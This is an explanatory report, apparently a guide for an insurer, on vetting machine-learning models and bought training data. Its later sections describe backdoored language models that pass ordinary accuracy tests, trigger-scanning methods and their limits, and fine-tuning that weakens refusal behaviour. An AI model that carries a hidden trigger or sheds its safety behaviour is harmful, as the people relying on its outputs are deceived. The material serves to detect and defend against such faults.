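Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the alerts caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since the model can't score them properly. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts there would have caught only about 42% of all cases. The alerts were also live during the study and may have influenced which patients got the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. All four sites had trained the model on their own records, so the results can't show how well it would perform at a new site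 without local training.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, come closer to the procedure an insurer should follow. They trained the second version on 2023 records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then tested it there on 198,494 visits from 2024, with its scores hidden from clinicians. They calculated the sample size and set the rules for choosing thresholds in advance. They also scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis, which gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

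Their breakdown by type of visit shows that, under the definition used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was high largely because most visits ended with the patient going home, and those patients are easy to tell apart from the very ill. An insurer could get a similarly misleading result by testing its classifier mostly on trivial claims that no investigator would open.

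### Models that tie on the original test

A supplier can choose between several versions of a model only if some test separates them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data. For example, a software firm's tests on motor claims might give the same score to a fraud classifier that looks for repair bills that don't match the damage and one that looks for photographs taken at night. On household claims, where people find burst pipes at all hours, only the first approach might work.

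Models that score almost the same on a standard test can perform differently in a new setting, even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values before training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, each with a different seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A mismatch between the old and new data alone would have lowered every copy's accuracy by about the same amount, but some copies did much better than others, and the standard test did not show which ones would.

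They found the same pattern in models much like the insurer's, which start from a pretrained model and are trained further. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed only in the random start of that further training. Their scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test, and the difference was too large to be explained by the smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712). In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain. The researchers call that result exploratory, and it could be a fluke because they checked several skin types.

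The insurer did its own further training, so it can train ten copies with different seeds and compare them on household claims. It then has to test the best copy on fresh claims, because that copy's score in the comparison is partly luck. If the insurer had only downloaded a finished model, it couldn't produce more copies, but it could still run what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. These include separate results for each group of cases, a test on deliberately altered data (such as scanned paper letters), and pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. If a claim's fraud score changes when the insurer changes only the customer's surname, something is wrong, even if the model's average accuracy is high.

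### Splitting a drop into its parts

When a model does worse in a new setting, the deployer needs to know whether the mix of cases has changed or whether the same cases now have different right answers. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), researchers write the change in average error as the sum of two parts:

- changed mix = old error rates applied to the new mix − old error rates applied to the old mix
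- changed relation = new error rates applied to the new mix − old error rates applied to the new mix

Suppose the insurer buys a smaller competitor and starts using the language model on the competitor's letters too. Of the insurer's own letters, 80% are short and 20% are long. The model is wrong on 5% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, so its overall error rate is 8%. Half of the competitor's letters are long. The model is still wrong on 5% of the short ones, but it is wrong on 30% of the long ones, so its overall error rate is 17.5%.

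Applying the old error rates to the new mix would give an overall error rate of 12.5%. So 4.5 points of the rise come from the larger share of long letters, and the other 5 points from the higher error rate on them. This split is partly a matter of convention. If the insurer instead applied the new error rates to the old mix, it would attribute 7.5 points to the change in mix and 2 to the higher error rate. The insurer should choose one method and use it consistently.

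The two parts need different repairs. If the mix has changed, the insurer can collect more examples of long letters or send long letters to a human. A changed relation is harder to fix. If, for example, the competitor's customers write the month before the day, "03/04" means 4 March instead of 3 April. More of the insurer's own letters wouldn't help, so somebody would have to label the competitor's.

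The formula needs error rates for the same kinds of case in both settings, and these aren't always available. The insurer can't know how the model used to perform on handwritten letters if it never received any. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the relation between inputs and answers only on cases common to both settings. The rest of the drop is split into two terms, one for moving from the old mix to the common cases and one for moving from the common cases to the new mix. If the settings have few cases in common, it is hard to attribute much of the drop to either cause with confidence. The insurer is likely to have this problem with its fraud classifier, since burst pipes don't occur in motor claims and the software firm hasn't shared its data.

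Splitting the average can also miss a problem that affects only one group. The 2025 method therefore looks next for subgroups where performance drops sharply, and then for the specific variables that might explain the drop.

### Public benchmarks and language models

For a general-purpose language model, the supplier's evidence usually consists of scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The model may have seen these questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers collect training data from web pages that contain the benchmark, or from blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may use similar questions in later training, and a few add the benchmark on purpose to climb the rankings. Filters that remove exact copies of the questions don't catch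 paraphrases.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of deliberately contaminating a small language model. It compares a copy trained on 15,000 clean examples with one trained on slightly less data in total, made up of 10,000 clean examples and three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated copy beat it on two of the six. Few real leaks would be as thorough as three full repetitions, so the gain of about 11 points is probably near the high end for a model of this kind.

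Keeping a benchmark behind a login only partly protects it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that restricted questions can still reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train it on the answers of another model that has seen them. A score can also lose its value without a leak. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), developers who spend years improving on one benchmark end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

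That study recommends holding back some test questions for later use. The insurer can use its unpublished letters for this, ideally ones that arrived after the model's release. But to test a hosted model, the insurer has to send each letter to the supplier, and it then depends on the supplier's promise not to train on customer data. The insurer should keep the correct answers on its own machines and add new letters for each round. If the model does clearly better on letters from earlier rounds than on equally difficult new ones, the old letters may have leaked.

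### Can one robustness score stand for the rest?

All this testing would take less work if one measure could stand in for the rest. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a measure by testing more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animals, finding cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite pictures. It measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy on shifted data, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, calibration, and the ability to detect entirely unfamiliar kinds of input.

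The researchers adjusted for the method used to build each model and compared the five measures in pairs. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that, on all three tasks, models that held up better on shifted data also tended to be better calibrated. The researchers warn that the pattern may be specific to the range of scores in their sample. It also may not carry over to an insurer's letters, because all three tasks involve images.

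More recent evidence is mixed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) compared models trained with 100 different seeds per dataset and found a moderate link between better performance and less variation from seed to seed in forecasting, but no significant link in image classification. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that language models give more consistent answers on tasks they do well, with similar results for two further measures of robustness. But that pattern comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, so the insurer can't use it to tell which of two equally accurate models is more robust. A model can also be consistent without being well calibrated or resistant to manipulation.

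Corso and colleagues offer a combined score, the average of the five measures, but acknowledge that it loses detail. A model with 0.9 on four measures and 0.4 on the fifth gets the same 0.8 as a model with 0.8 on all five. Their measure for shifted data divides accuracy on that data by accuracy on unshifted data, so a less accurate model can score higher. A model that falls from 90% to 80% scores 0.89, while one that gets 50% on both scores a perfect 1. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a study of software that predicts how road users will move, gets round this by reporting two figures for each model. One compares the model with a simple baseline method, and the other compares it with its own results on unshifted data.

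The insurer should set a separate pass mark for each property it needs and reject a classifier that misses any of them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work by Corso and colleagues, gives regulators similar advice in a published summary. It warns against using a single specification or test for reliability and recommends deciding which aspects of reliability matter for each use.

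## Checking pretrained models for inherited faults

A pretrained model can pass a local accuracy test and still carry a fault from its earlier training. The test averages over the cases in its sample, so it can hide a fault that affects only a small group of them, and it will miss one that affects only inputs outside the sample. It can also miss faults in behaviour it doesn't score, such as whether a language model refuses an improper request.

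Further training on local data doesn't reliably remove these faults. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why using a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. After each training example, the weights change in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) × x

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights, y the right answer (0 or 1) and σ the function that turns the total into a probability. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. Suppose the software firm's motor classifier learned to give higher fraud scores to claims from brokers, and the household dataset that the insurer bought contains no broker claims. Training on that dataset would leave the weight for "broker" where it was, and the classifier would still add to the score of the first burst-pipe claim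 that a broker sends in. Models with many layers are less tidy, because training can also change the features themselves, but the same thing happens to a degree.

### Bias that survives further training

Salman and colleagues tested whether image models inherit faults from pretraining. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on the altered collection. They then adapted the model to other tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a new picture misled these adapted models more often than it misled models pretrained without the squares. The effect was weaker when the researchers retrained every layer than when they retrained only the last one. The number of dog pictures with squares made no clear difference to how much bias carried over, so a supplier's assurance that a fault was rare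 in its training data is little reassurance that adapted models won't inherit it.

The researchers found the same pattern with biases more natural than yellow squares. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on a set with too many old men and young women, then adapted it to a balanced set of women's faces. The adapted model still tended to classify men as old. When they retrained only the last layer, the bias remained even if the new data included as many men as women.

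Their most convincing experiment involved a bias that nobody had planted or amplified. Ordinary ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After further training on CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset with no tennis-ball category, the models were still sensitive to yellow circles. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not, so the bias must have come from the original training.

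Findings differ somewhat on how hard inherited bias is to remove. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit biases, but that relatively minor changes to the new training data could correct them, often with a negligible loss in performance. Salman and colleagues could remove the yellow-square bias by scattering squares evenly across the new data, but only if they retrained every layer. Both methods require the deployer to know which bias to correct.

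The insurer can look for one by comparing error rates between groups before and after its own training. In this invented example, it runs three models on 1,000 honest claims from brokers and 1,000 that customers sent in directly:

| Model | Honest broker claims flagged | Honest direct claims flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original download | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| After further training | 16% | 9% | 7 points |
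| Trained from scratch on household claims | 12% | 11% | 1 point |

Further training improved the classifier for both groups but removed only 3 points of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining 7 points is about 4 to 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The last row suggests that the gap comes from the motor classifier rather than the household data. Without that row, the insurer couldn't tell which of the two caused it.

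The problem would hardly affect the overall figures. If brokers submit 14% of honest claims, closing the gap would raise the classifier's specificity from about 90% to 91%.

### Safety behaviour lost in further training

Suppliers usually train their language models to refuse harmful requests, and further training for a particular task can weaken this behaviour. The insurer uses its hosted language model as supplied, so it doesn't have this problem yet. If it considered switching to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and training it further on customers' letters, it would need to know whether the model still refused, for example, to write a fake repair invoice after that training.

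*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful data does. *DataShield* (2026) offers a partial explanation. After harmless further training, the models it examined still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but they had become more inclined to comply. A test that only has a model label requests as harmful or harmless might therefore miss the change.

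The insurer should put the same requests to the model before and after training and compare three rates. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: harmful requests refused | 372 of 400 (93%) | 316 of 400 (79%) |
| Violation rate: harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 12 of 400 (3%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Over-refusal rate: harmless requests refused | 16 of 200 (8%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

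The refusal rate fell by 14 points but the violation rate rose by only 7, because some of the new replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Such a reply may explain why a fake invoice is a bad idea, or it may be nonsense. The last row matters because a model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, including a customer's question about how to report a burglary.

The loss of safety varies a lot from model to model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, scored publicly available models against the related official versions. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official version. However, one of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, so it hadn't lost any safety behaviour in further training. Without it, the average loss is about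 3.1 points, and most of that comes from a single model that scored 14.2 points lower. Another scored 6.2 points higher than the official version. In a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B, the average safety score didn't fall, and the main problem was that the models refused more harmless requests.

The sample isn't typical of public models either, since Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some that were meant to be unsafe. One model lost only 1.9 points even though its makers had tried to remove its refusals, which raises some doubt about how sensitive the score is.

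In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on five harmless datasets, with five passes through each dataset, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, when the models were usually best at their new task, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before training. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth was safer.

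Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to an unsafe request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Results also changed with the choice of test questions, and the refusal rate and the violation rate didn't always move together. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 further-trained versions of two models, adds that safety scores depend on the random seed used in training and on the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

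The insurer should therefore keep the questions, judge and temperature fixed, repeat each test several times, and have someone read a sample of the replies. If it finds a real loss, it can try one of several published repair methods and rerun the same tests, but it shouldn't assume a method will work on a model somebody else trained. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, bases its advice on models its own developers had weakened, and they leave open whether it applies to a third-party model with an unknown history.

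### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Ordinary test cases can miss a backdoor because they seldom contain its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in one letter in 100,000. A test on 10,000 letters would have about a 10% chance of including the phrase, and one wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. The models' average accuracy on four public benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' accuracy. Scores on one benchmark, which tests truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% for some kinds of backdoor, and the researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But detecting a shift requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a model from a stranger rarely has.

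Researchers report a backdoored model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on ordinary inputs) alongside its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. They also need to know how often the same behaviour occurs without the trigger. Suppose a certain phrase makes an insurer's fraud classifier treat claims as honest. The insurer adds the phrase to 200 known frauds, and the classifier lets 195 through, an attack success rate of 97.5%. Without the phrase it lets 40 through, its usual miss rate of 20%. The insurer can run this test only on a phrase it already suspects, and finding the phrase is harder than testing it.

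### Scanning a model for triggers

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

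1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of its poisoned examples.
2. It searches the output for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention to the question after the trigger, its output may become less varied, and its usual answer may become much less likely.
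4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The detection rate varied between model families, from 12 of 12 in one to four of six in another.

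Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The scanner flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to about 23%. Even a small false-alarm rate would matter if backdoors are rare. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner flagged 88% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones, about eleven in twelve flagged models would be clean. A flag should probably lead to a closer look at the model and its supplier before anyone makes an accusation.

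The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Language models already contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish to any message that starts with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for every hidden rule would give many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no such knowledge, but the two positions seem closer than they sound. The last step in their experiments used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so they did need a rough idea of what kind of harm to look for.

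Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes the scanner's limits: it needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one defence among several. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by a topic, the Harry Potter books, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. That experiment used a single setting and didn't run the whole scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often find nothing useful.

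Another approach is to test a long list of possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the test measures how well the method recognises a trigger, not how often it would find one. Some models were also so easy to mislead that almost any token worked. In one that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

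A detector's false-alarm rate may not hold in a new setting either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how further training changed a model's weights. Its published false-alarm rate came from clean models that had all been through the same kind of training. When the researchers changed one training option, the detector flagged two of six clean models. After they adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. The insurer should ask what kinds of clean model a detector's makers tested it on.

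These checks are of limited use for the claims system. The insurer can't scan the hosted language model because it doesn't have the model's files, and it can't use Microsoft's scanner on the fraud classifier because the scanner is for models that generate text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that older methods, which search directly for an input that triggers the planted behaviour, may work for classifiers with only a few possible outputs, so the insurer could try one of those. It shouldn't assume that its own further training has removed a backdoor. According to Microsoft, researchers at Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

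### Errors that related models share

Suppose the insurer adds a second language model as a check on the first. Both models read every letter, and a person looks at the letters they disagree on. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, and models derived from the same pretrained model often make the same ones.

The usual measure is the agreement rate when both models are wrong:

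agreement on errors = questions on which both give the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both get wrong

If two models each pick one of the three wrong answers to a four-option question at random, they agree a third of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60%, against 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42% against 13%. Almost every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than expected by chance.

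Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But on the larger leaderboard, models with the same architecture (basic design) agreed about 8 points more, and models from the same developer about 7 points more, after the researchers controlled for other differences such as accuracy. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

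Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models had different developers and designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

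The insurer also needs to count how often both models fail together, because the agreement rate doesn't measure this. In this invented example, models A and B belong to the same family, and each misreads 100 of the same 1,000 letters. The figures in brackets are those expected if the models' errors were independent.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 (810) | 40 (90) |
| A wrong | 40 (90) | 60 (10) |

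If the errors were independent, B would be right on 90 of the 100 letters that A misreads, but here it is right on only 40. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 45 of the 60 letters that both misread, the check misses those 45 errors because the models agree, and it catches only 55 of A's 100 errors. With independent errors, and the same wrong answer on a third of the letters that both misread, it would catch about 97.

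Even two unrelated models would probably both fail on more than 10 letters, because some handwriting is hard for any model to read. The insurer should therefore run several candidates on the same labelled letters and choose the one that catches the most errors made by A. That model may be slightly less accurate than B but make different mistakes from A.

Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues used models to mark each other's answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family. If the insurer uses one language model to grade another, it should check some of the grades against letters that people have labelled.

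When many firms use similar models, they can all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates, but an honest customer whose claim one insurer's model handles badly could have similar trouble with the next insurer.

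### Traits passed on through generated data

Two models can also share a trait because one trained on text the other wrote, even if the text seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes started naming cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in several of OpenAI's models, and also in a smaller model from the Qwen family.

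The experiments used fairly unusual conditions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which teacher and student start as the same model, and the student trains on 10,000 of the teacher's outputs after researchers have removed any visible reference to the trait. The student trains with LoRA, a method that needs little compute and leaves the original weights unchanged while training a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to that method. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works.

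Part of the trait seems to be passed on through how often the teacher uses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. In tests on small models, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect. A filter that looks for suspicious words would find nothing in such data.

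This could matter to the insurer if it runs short of real letters, has an open-weight model write 10,000 artificial ones, and then trains a copy of the same model on them. The insurer should test the copy before and after training, and for more than the trait it is worried about, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. The inventory should also record which model wrote the artificial letters. Using a model from another family to write them would at least avoid the shared starting point, but the insurer would still have to check the letters for ordinary mistakes.

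## Checking training data that came from others

Many of a model's faults come from its training data, and a deployer who buys or downloads that data can check it for faults before training. Suppose the insurer buys a dataset of 50,000 household claims in 200 files, and the seller supplies another 1,000 claims for testing. The table lists six checks in order, with a measure and an invented result for each.

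| Check | Measure | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and permitted use | Records with a documented original source ÷ all records | 41,000 ÷ 50,000 = 82% |
| Match to local claims | Local claim types with at least 200 known frauds in the dataset ÷ all local claim types | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Label quality | Wrong labels in a random sample ÷ labels checked | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Duplicates | Surplus copies ÷ all records | 3,000 ÷ 50,000 = 6% |
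| Overlap with test data | Test records that also appear in the training data ÷ test records | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |
| Tampering | Files whose hash has changed ÷ all files | 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5% |

The percentages aren't comparable. The insurer can delete extra copies in an afternoon, but one changed file is reason enough to stop until the seller explains it. Guidance from the Australian Government suggests setting minimum data quality thresholds for each use. A dataset could be good enough for sorting letters but not for accusing customers of fraud.

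### Origin and permitted use

A record has a known origin if the insurer can trace it to whoever collected it and find out when and how. The name of a download site isn't enough. Kaggle, for example, hosts hundreds of thousands of datasets, some with no information about their source.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that are widely used in medical research. The team found 124 published papers that used them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). According to a statement from the Australian university QUT (2026), the datasets met none of the nine provenance criteria in a standard reporting checklist, and journals have retracted seven of the papers. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built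 on dodgy datasets* adds that doctors had probably used three of the models trained on the data in practice, and that two stroke risk calculators were still online.

Data of unknown origin may be genuine, but there may be no way to check. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* describes a model trained on 1,000 public records, and its authors acknowledge that they can't confirm whether the records came from real patients. They use the data only to test methods, which seems right.

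Wide use can also make a dataset look better supported than it is, because fifty papers that test models on the same public dataset aren't fifty independent confirmations. A review of kidney disease models, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, therefore records which studies share a dataset.

The insurer should record permission separately from origin, because a customer who wrote to another insurer may never have agreed to the sale of the letter. Retraction Watch mentions that the publisher Springer Nature took action on nearly 40 publications whose authors had trained models on children's faces without consent or verification.

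### Match to local claims

The two claim types with too few frauds in the example are storm damage and subsidence. If they make up 18% of the insurer's claims, the classifier will have learned little about fraud in that share of the claims it checks.

Counting claims by type doesn't show whether the claims within each type are typical. *Balancing between A and I*, an article on cancer prediction, points out that people appear in health records for a reason, so models built on those records are trained on too few healthy people. A fraud dataset may have a similar bias if it consists mainly of claims that somebody already found suspicious. Even its honest claims would then be ones that looked odd, and the classifier would have been trained on few routine claims, such as those for a burst pipe.

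### Estimating label errors

To estimate the label-error rate, the insurer draws 400 claims at random and has two people relabel them without seeing the seller's labels. They find that 12 of the seller's labels, or 3%, are wrong. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, so the full dataset probably contains between about 900 and 2,600 wrong labels. The same 400 checks would give nearly the same percentage interval for a dataset of 50 million claims.

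The error rate for one label can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 40 of the 400 claims were labelled "fraudulent", and 8 of the 12 errors were among them. Then 20% of the fraud labels are wrong, compared with about 1% of the honest ones. With only 40 fraud labels in the sample, the interval around that 20% is about 10% to 35%, so the insurer should check more fraud labels.

Wrong labels in training data can make a model worse, and in test data they can lead the insurer to choose the wrong model. In this example, the insurer compares classifiers C and D on 1,000 test claims, 30 of which are mislabelled.

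| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 970 correctly labelled claims | 950 | 940 |
| Matches the label on the 30 wrongly labelled claims | 2 | 25 |
| Measured accuracy | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| True accuracy | 97.8% | 94.5% |

With only two possible labels, a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label is right. D looks better because it repeats the labellers' mistakes, perhaps after training on claims that the same people had labelled. If C and D repeated the mistakes equally often, the measured gap between them would be correct. In the worst case, errors in 3% of the labels move the gap by 6 percentage points. That could reverse the ranking of two good models, which often differ by less than 6 points, but not a 20-point difference between a good model and a poor one.

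The best-known audit of test labels, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Software flagged labels that looked wrong, and five paid online workers reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, the rate was about 6%.

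Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the order almost reversed on the mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. The model ranked 1st on these images under the original labels fell to 29th after correction, and the one ranked last rose to 1st. These images made up only 2.9% of the set. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share had been about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

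They also asked experts to review a sample of ImageNet, including images that the software had passed. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers, and found an error rate closer to 20%. About half of those errors were images that two labels both fit, so the rate depends on whether such images count as errors. By the experts' count, the software had missed about three-quarters of the problems. The insurer can use such software to find labels to correct, but it still needs to check a random sample to estimate the error rate.

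A later paper, *The Social Construction of Categorical Data*, found that vague or locally defined categories in public datasets can bias a model. Better labelling within the same categories wouldn't fix this. The usual tests can miss the problem, even when they give results by subgroup, because the test cases come from the same dataset and use the same categories. If the seller counts a withdrawn claim as fraud and the insurer doesn't, a classifier can score perfectly on the seller's test claims by reproducing the seller's definition.

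### Duplicates and leakage

Duplicates give some claims extra weight in training. If the seller mislabelled a claim that appears five times, the classifier trains on the mistake five times. Software can find exact copies of a record quickly because they have the same hash. Near-copies take more work to find, but the insurer could look for claims with the same date, address and amount, then have someone compare the letters.

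Duplicates do more damage when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. This is a form of leakage, and it easily happens when someone shuffles a dataset and splits it without removing the copies first. The classifier can recognise the leaked claims instead of judging them, so its measured accuracy is a mixture:

measured accuracy = overlap rate × accuracy on leaked cases + (1 − overlap rate) × accuracy on new cases

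Suppose the classifier gets 99% of the leaked claims right and 80% of the new ones. With an overlap rate of 15%, its measured accuracy is 0.15 × 99% + 0.85 × 80% = 82.9%. If the classifier had scored 88% on motor claims, the true generalisation gap would be 8 percentage points, but the measured gap would be about 5. The insurer should discard the 150 leaked claims and score the classifier on the other 850.

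Related claims should also stay on the same side of the training-test split. Two letters about the same burst pipe may have hardly a sentence in common, but a classifier trained on one has an unfair advantage when tested on the other. The same can happen with claims from the same customer or storm.

A dataset with an overlap rate of zero can still leak if some of its information dates from after the prediction, as the investigators' notes left out of the local test did. *Balancing between A and I* describes a study that predicted how long cancer patients would live after their first tumour, using information about any second or third tumour. A patient has to survive long enough to develop a second tumour, so this information inflated the results. A bought dataset may contain such information in a column with a name like "payment stopped", so the insurer needs to find out when each column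 was filled in.

### Merged COVID-19 datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many models for diagnosing the disease from chest images. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of such models and concluded that none was fit for clinical use, according to *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* lists the review's reasons, including biased datasets, poor data integration and insufficient validation.

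Much of the trouble came from merging public collections that shared images. According to the survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, it is highly likely that developers used some images more than once, because several online collections drew on the same source. None of the papers in the survey discussed the problem. The survey recommends measuring how similar the images are to find duplicates in the training and test data.

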